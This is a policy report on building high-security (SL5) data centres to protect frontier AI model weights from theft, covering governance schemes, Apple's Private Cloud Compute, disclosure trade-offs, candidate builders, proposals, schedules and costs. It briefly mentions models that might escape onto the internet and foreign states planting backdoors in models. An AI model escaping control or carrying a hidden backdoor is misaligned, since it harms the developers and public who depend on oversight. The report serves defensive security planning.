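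*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven American systems for enforcing security rules and sketches three for AI. One is a certification scheme run by the industry, with outside audits and a public register of firms that pass. Another makes security a condition of selling to the federal government. The third is a legal duty, with inspections, protection for whistleblowers and independent attacks by government testers. Mitch and colleagues expect only the legal duty to set standards high enough for defence against states, but also expect it to be the most burdensome. It is the only one of the three that lists government attacks among its checks, and the results of those attacks would be stronger evidence for a claim about SL5 than a certificate.

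### Apple's published evidence

Apple's Private Cloud Compute shows how much a company can publish about a secure service while running it. The system, announced in 2024, handles AI requests too demanding for Apple's phones and computers. It is designed to keep users' requests private, even from Apple's staff, rather than to protect model weights.

Apple puts a fingerprint of every version of the servers' software in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite. A phone checks a server's attestation before sending it a request, and doesn't use the server if its software isn't in the log. Apple also publishes the software itself for researchers to examine, with source code for some important parts and a tool for running the software on a Mac. It offers up to $1 million to anyone who can run their own code on the servers with full privileges.

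The most useful part of Apple's design is that customers' phones connect only to servers running published software, so Apple can't secretly run a different version. A weight facility could do the same by having the key server release the key to the weights only to programs whose fingerprints are in a public log. Two corrupt custodians could still approve a harmful program, but the log would keep a permanent public record of it. For this to help, someone outside the company has to watch the log, and the key server should wait a day or two after each new entry before it releases the key.

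Apple's evidence has gaps that a weight facility would have to fill. Researchers can study the software at home, but they can't test the guards or look for an extra cable in the data centre. They also have to trust Apple's account of its chips and of how it inspects its servers. An unclaimed prize is hard to interpret, both because nobody knows how many people tried for it, which leaves no n for the formula, and because a state that found a flaw would have no interest in $1 million.

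A weight facility could get more from a bounty by selling researchers the limiter, with drawings, and paying anyone who gets a single byte past its allowance. It could record how many units it sold and how many hours buyers reported spending on them, which would be a rough count but much better than none.

### What publication gives away

The obvious objection to sharing this information is that it helps thieves. A floor plan saves an intruder weeks of work, and he can use a list of past failures to decide where to start.

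Cryptographers have mostly answered the objection to publishing designs in their own field. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy has everything except the key. The argument is even stronger for a data centre facing an attacker with 1,000 people and years to prepare, because that attacker will probably get the drawings anyway. Secrecy then mainly keeps outside experts from finding mistakes. Publishing the design does help criminals and less capable states, but a facility that needs secrecy to stop them does not qualify as SL5.

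The principle doesn't apply to everything. The limiter works whether or not a thief understands it, but monitoring works much less well against someone who knows its thresholds. If a company published that its staff rarely notice thefts below 1 gigabyte a day, a thief would stay below that amount. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing redacted reports and giving the full ones to boards, executives and some regulators. They also describe letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on site under strict confidentiality agreements. A full test report should be handled this way, since it would contain much of what a thief needs to know to break in.

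| Release | Examples |
|---|---|
| Straight away | The claim and its assumptions; the limiter's design and proof; fingerprints of approved programs; the number of tests and their results; the testers' time and starting access |
| After every affected site has a fix | Flaws that testers found; how they got in; how long staff took to notice |
| Only to auditors, vetted peers or officials | Detection thresholds and rates; guards' schedules; custodians' names; floor plans; weaknesses without a fix |

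Whether to publish the cap itself is a borderline case. Keeping it secret protects little, because a thief who controls the servers can measure it in minutes. But publishing both the cap and the theft time would reveal the size of the compressed file, which competitors would like to know. The company can publish only the time, such as 2 days at full speed for the smallest usable copy, and let auditors check the figures behind it.

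Flaws in chips are the hardest to handle because a company may be unable to fix them until the next generation of chips arrives. Publishing the details would expose every other data centre with the same hardware, but telling no one would leave those data centres unable to protect themselves. The company should immediately tell the manufacturer and vetted peers about the flaw and explain which extra precautions reduce the risk. It should then remove from its public assurance case any claim that depended on the chip, even if it can't yet explain why publicly.

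## Getting a first facility built

No single kind of organisation has all four things a builder needs to produce a convincing record of resisted attacks: weights that a state would want to steal, customers who use the model every day, staff who have passed serious vetting, and testers nearly as good as a state's.

### Who could build it

The table is a judgement about typical organisations in the United States, where the main proposals come from.

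| Builder | Frontier weights | Customers' traffic | Cleared staff | State-level testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Yes | Yes | Few | No |
| Cloud provider | Only as a host | Only as a host | Some, at sites for government work | No |
| Government laboratory | No | Government users only | Yes | Yes, through the intelligence agencies |
| Consortium | If a member lends them | If a member redirects it | If the government joins | If the government joins |

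An AI company could start soonest, because it owns the model and knows which software the enclave needs. But it has little reason to pay for SL5 on its own. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report on weights, points out that much of the harm would fall on other people. If a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits wouldn't suffer. A company that spends heavily on security also risks falling behind competitors that don't. The companies are at least interested, since OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer contributed to Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft, though the draft notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse it.

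Cloud providers have buildings, power and staff who run AI clusters. Some are moving into classified work. Constantin (2026) reports in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and the defence contractor Leidos will run CoreWeave's cloud in data centres accredited for classified information.

The provider's main weakness is that the weights belong to its customers, who have to trust its technicians. In October 2026, CoreWeave announced that customers can hold their own encryption keys and decide when its staff get access. It also intends to offer NVIDIA's newest confidential computing on eight-chip machines. These are the company's claims about its own product. Its technicians would still work beside the servers, where they could try physical attacks like those of 2025.

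A government laboratory has guards, cleared staff and land, and it can ask the intelligence agencies to test its security by attacking it. In the closest public precedent, NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, announced in June that it had set up a cloud for secret nuclear data with Amazon Web Services. The cloud combines government security rules with a commercial provider's technology, but it holds the government's own data. More space may be available, since the Energy Department asked in 2025 for information about putting AI infrastructure on its land. RAND's *Locating AI Data Centers on DOE Land* (2025) was one of the responses. However, a laboratory has no frontier model and no paying customers. An AI company would also have to decide whether to store its most valuable file in a building owned by a government that might want the file for itself.

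A consortium could share the cost, and no member would fall behind the others by paying. The SL5 Task Force comes closest to this, with about 100 people in its technical group from AI companies, government and data-centre firms, but it has no building or model. Members would probably hesitate to put their best models in a building run partly by competitors, although giving each member a separate enclave with its own keys would help.

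The most plausible builder is therefore a partnership. The government would own the site, vet the staff and supply the attackers, an AI company would supply the model, and a cloud provider would run the machines. But government users send far less traffic than the public, so the first facility would be a poor test of a public gateway. An AI company would have to build the public version later, around the tested enclave.

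### Four proposals

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published Nevo's 2025 plan for a national sprint to SL5 over two to three years. The White House would coordinate the sprint, which would begin with a feasibility study, including whether an existing government or commercial site could be converted. The defence or energy department would then run small pilots that use models but don't train them. Full-scale facilities would follow, which the government would own and run with private partners, much as it does the national laboratories.

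Nevo expects the full-scale facilities to need "tens of billions" of dollars but gives no price for the study or the pilots. He also wants the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every quarter using flaws that nobody else knows about, a test that no private red team could offer.

IFP made a narrower recommendation of its own in an August 2026 report on automated AI research. It wants defence and intelligence agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and research centres such as RAND to agree on guidelines for protecting weights. These groups would then test the guidelines in an SL4 or SL5 cluster at a government facility, with hardware donated by industry. Companies could move their weights there in an emergency, and evaluators could use it to test models that might otherwise escape onto the internet. IFP recommends a separate data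 centre for developing ways to verify what AI chips are doing, because verification equipment might give a thief another way in.

In August, RAND called for prototypes of its secure inference data centre. According to IFP, RAND estimates that a proof of concept would cost $37–50 million and an enterprise-scale version $277–345 million. RAND has "high confidence" that such a centre could protect its model weights for five years using hardware already on sale. It bases that confidence on analysis, because nobody has built such a centre and tested it against attacks.

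The SL5 Task Force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which is a weaker aim than having a facility in use. Its host, the Institute for Security and Technology, plans prototypes of individual security measures. It thinks that if nothing changes, AI systems will probably pass important thresholds in automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

| Proposal | Next step | Budget | Date |
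|---|---|---|---|
| Nevo | Feasibility study, then inference pilots | Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale sites; none given for earlier steps | Two to three years |
| IFP | Guidelines and a prototype in a government facility | Uses RAND's estimates | None given |
| RAND | Detailed design and prototypes | $37–50 million, then $277–345 million | None given |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Measures with long lead times | None given | Option by 2028 or 2029 |

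The prices are far apart because RAND's covers a building that only runs models, while Nevo's full-scale sites would presumably train them too, which takes many more chips.

### What has started

As of December 2026, there is no public sign that any government or company has funded an SL5 facility or begun to build one. A classified project might leave no public sign, and companies rarely announce what they spend on security.

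The American government has started by drafting guidance. According to the law firm Wiley Rein, the NIST draft on AI data centres responds to the administration's AI Action Plan, which called for new technical standards for high-security sites. NIST's companion work on buildings, suppliers and staff is still to come, so a builder can't yet use the guidance to plan a whole facility.

Suppliers have gone further with isolated systems for other purposes. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the software company Palantir now offers government agencies NVIDIA's open models on isolated systems. Agencies can train these models on their own data and keep the resulting weights. Anyone can download the original models, so the product offers little evidence about guarding frontier weights. But an agency could use a system like this for the early tests,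 which need an open model.

Britain is also funding Keystone, the project to build verified software for serving models, and RAND is paying for the WireGuard proof. If either succeeds, the first builder will have less software to write and check.

### Site and chips first

Nobody has published a schedule for a complete facility, so the one below is illustrative. It assumes one small inference site, a decision in January 2027 and an existing building that the owner can convert.

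| Period | Site and chips | Staff and software | Procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2027 | Choose the building; order current chips; ask manufacturers for better ones | Agree who will vet staff | None yet |
| July 2027–June 2028 | Build the sealed room; inspect deliveries | Vet the custodians; write the key server; prove the limiter | First drafts |
| July–December 2028 | Install the racks; test devices and shielding | Train staff with dummy weights | Practise escorts, alarms and shutdowns; run the 30-day test |
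| January–June 2029 | Six-month campaign | Six-month campaign | Six-month campaign |
| July–December 2029 | Repairs and retests | Repairs and retests | Open with an older model |

On this schedule, the owner would have a tested building in the second half of 2029, just within the Task Force's target. If choosing the site took an extra year, the owner would miss that target.

The first site has to use chips that are already on sale, since chips that don't depend on the server's main processor might not arrive until 2030 or 2031. The owner should still ask for those chips now, because later sites will need them. RAND similarly advises companies protecting research ideas to plan items with long lead times now, even if they won't finish them for years.

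Procedures can come last because they are easy to change. After a failed test, staff can rewrite an escort rule in a day, but moving a wall takes months.

Getting power is often the slowest part of building a large data centre. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that how soon a site starts running affects its returns more than energy prices or tax incentives do. It estimated that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life. If that loss builds up evenly, a one-month delay would cost about $42 million, roughly the price of RAND's proof of concept. Owners therefore have a strong reason not to delay a large commercial site for security experiments.

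A small inference site largely avoids this problem. Three racks, each drawing somewhat more than 100 kilowatts, need well under a megawatt in total, which many existing buildings can supply. A secure site for training frontier models would need far more power and would have to join the same queue as other sites.

The Task Force's other target, switching to SL5 within six months of deciding to, is harder to reconcile with testing, because a six-month test campaign would use up the whole period. The owner has to test the building with dummy weights before anyone decides to use it. Until then, the chips have no frontier model to run, and IFP notes that AI chips cost far more than the electricity they use. The owner could recover some of the cost by running open models for customers.

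### What the estimates leave out

Chips would be only part of the cost of a small site. IFP says rack-scale AI systems can cost over $3 million each, so the three racks at one hypothetical site might cost about $10 million. A testing campaign by 20 people takes 10 person-years, or $4 million at an assumed $400,000 per person-year.

There are no public prices for a tamper-resistant limiter, for private vetting at the highest level or for guards who can arrive within five minutes at any hour. Nobody has published an estimate of the research time lost to security rules either, although this could be the largest cost for a company that does its research inside the isolated network. A company with 1,000 researchers who each cost $500,000 a year would lose $50 million a year if the rules wasted a tenth of their time. That equals RAND's upper estimate for the whole proof of concept.

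Building security in from the start is probably cheaper than adding it later, as IAPS argues, though IAPS doesn't estimate the saving. It also argues that building security in is simpler, and that some features can't be added afterwards.

### Whether the weights are worth guarding

Paying for a facility makes financial sense if

Δp × L > C

where

- Δp is the amount by which the facility lowers the chance of a theft
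- L is the loss if a theft happens
- C is the facility's cost.

Suppose the facility's cost, C, is $345 million, RAND's highest figure, and the facility lowers the chance of theft over its life (Δp) by 20 percentage points. It then pays for itself if the loss from a theft, L, would be more than about $1.7 billion. If the company would bear only a tenth of the loss, L would have to exceed about $17 billion before the company had a reason to pay for the facility alone. Nobody has a good estimate of Δp or L, but several arguments bear on how large L is.

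A spy might get much of what he wants without stealing the weights. RAND reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, someone who learned two years' worth of a competitor's methods could train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing power. Such methods are often short enough to explain in a conversation, which an output cap would not prevent. The experts RAND consulted thought that attacks through people, including careless talk, were highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker.

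RAND still treats weight security as necessary, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. Someone who steals only the methods also needs the computing power to train a model. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, so a Chinese laboratory that is short of chips would gain more from stealing a finished model than from stealing the methods.

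Distillation is a more serious objection for a public service. IFP cites an American industry estimate that preventing Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models would add about seven months to the American lead. The industry benefits from a high figure. But if the estimate is roughly right, a company can lose much of its lead through the answers it sends to users, and it should spend money on detecting distillation as well as on the enclave. A model that only the company's own staff can use is much less exposed.

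Other developers also catch up without stealing anything. IFP estimates that Chinese and open models are around eight months behind the best models. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) uses a simplified economic model to argue that an AI capability tends to become cheaper to reproduce after someone has demonstrated it, so controls mostly delay its spread. The model doesn't estimate how long the delay would be.

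Because the lead over open models is only about eight months, slowing a theft is useful even if the thief eventually succeeds. A thief who starts on the day a model is finished and needs 200 days to get it out will have about six weeks before open models match it. The short lead also limits the benefit to the owner. Even a perfect facility protects each model's advantage for only about eight months, so it has to protect several generations of models to be worth its cost.

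Even a few months can matter if the stolen model is dangerous. IFP predicted in August that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. That gave defenders about four months to prepare for the attacks such a model would make possible. If a state had stolen Mythos when it was new, defenders would have had no such warning.

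Sabotage is another reason to pay for security, but it calls for different defences. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) reports that drones hit two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and that a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Signed code and inspected parts make it harder to plant a backdoor in a model, but they don't stop drones, and neither does an output cap. An owner worried about sabotage therefore also needs spare sites and stronger buildings.

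Automated AI research could raise the value of weights more than anything else. IFP expects that foreign states would make stealing a model a priority if it could do AI research by itself, because they could use it to train their own models. A thief with enough chips could keep improving the stolen model, so the theft would stay valuable for much longer than eight months. Evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI progress is mixed. IFP reports that Anthropic's tests show faster improvement with its recent Mythos models, while the research group Epoch AI had found no recent speed-up as of August.

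On this evidence, a proof of concept is worth funding now, but full-scale facilities are not yet. The proof of concept would cost $50 million or less, about a quarter of what Google reportedly spent on training Gemini Ultra, and construction time lost by waiting cannot be made up later. Spending tens of billions on full-scale facilities would be justified if models begin to do most of the research and testers fail to get the weights out of the proof of concept. The government has more reason than any one company to pay for the proof of concept, because the country would bear more of the loss from a theft.
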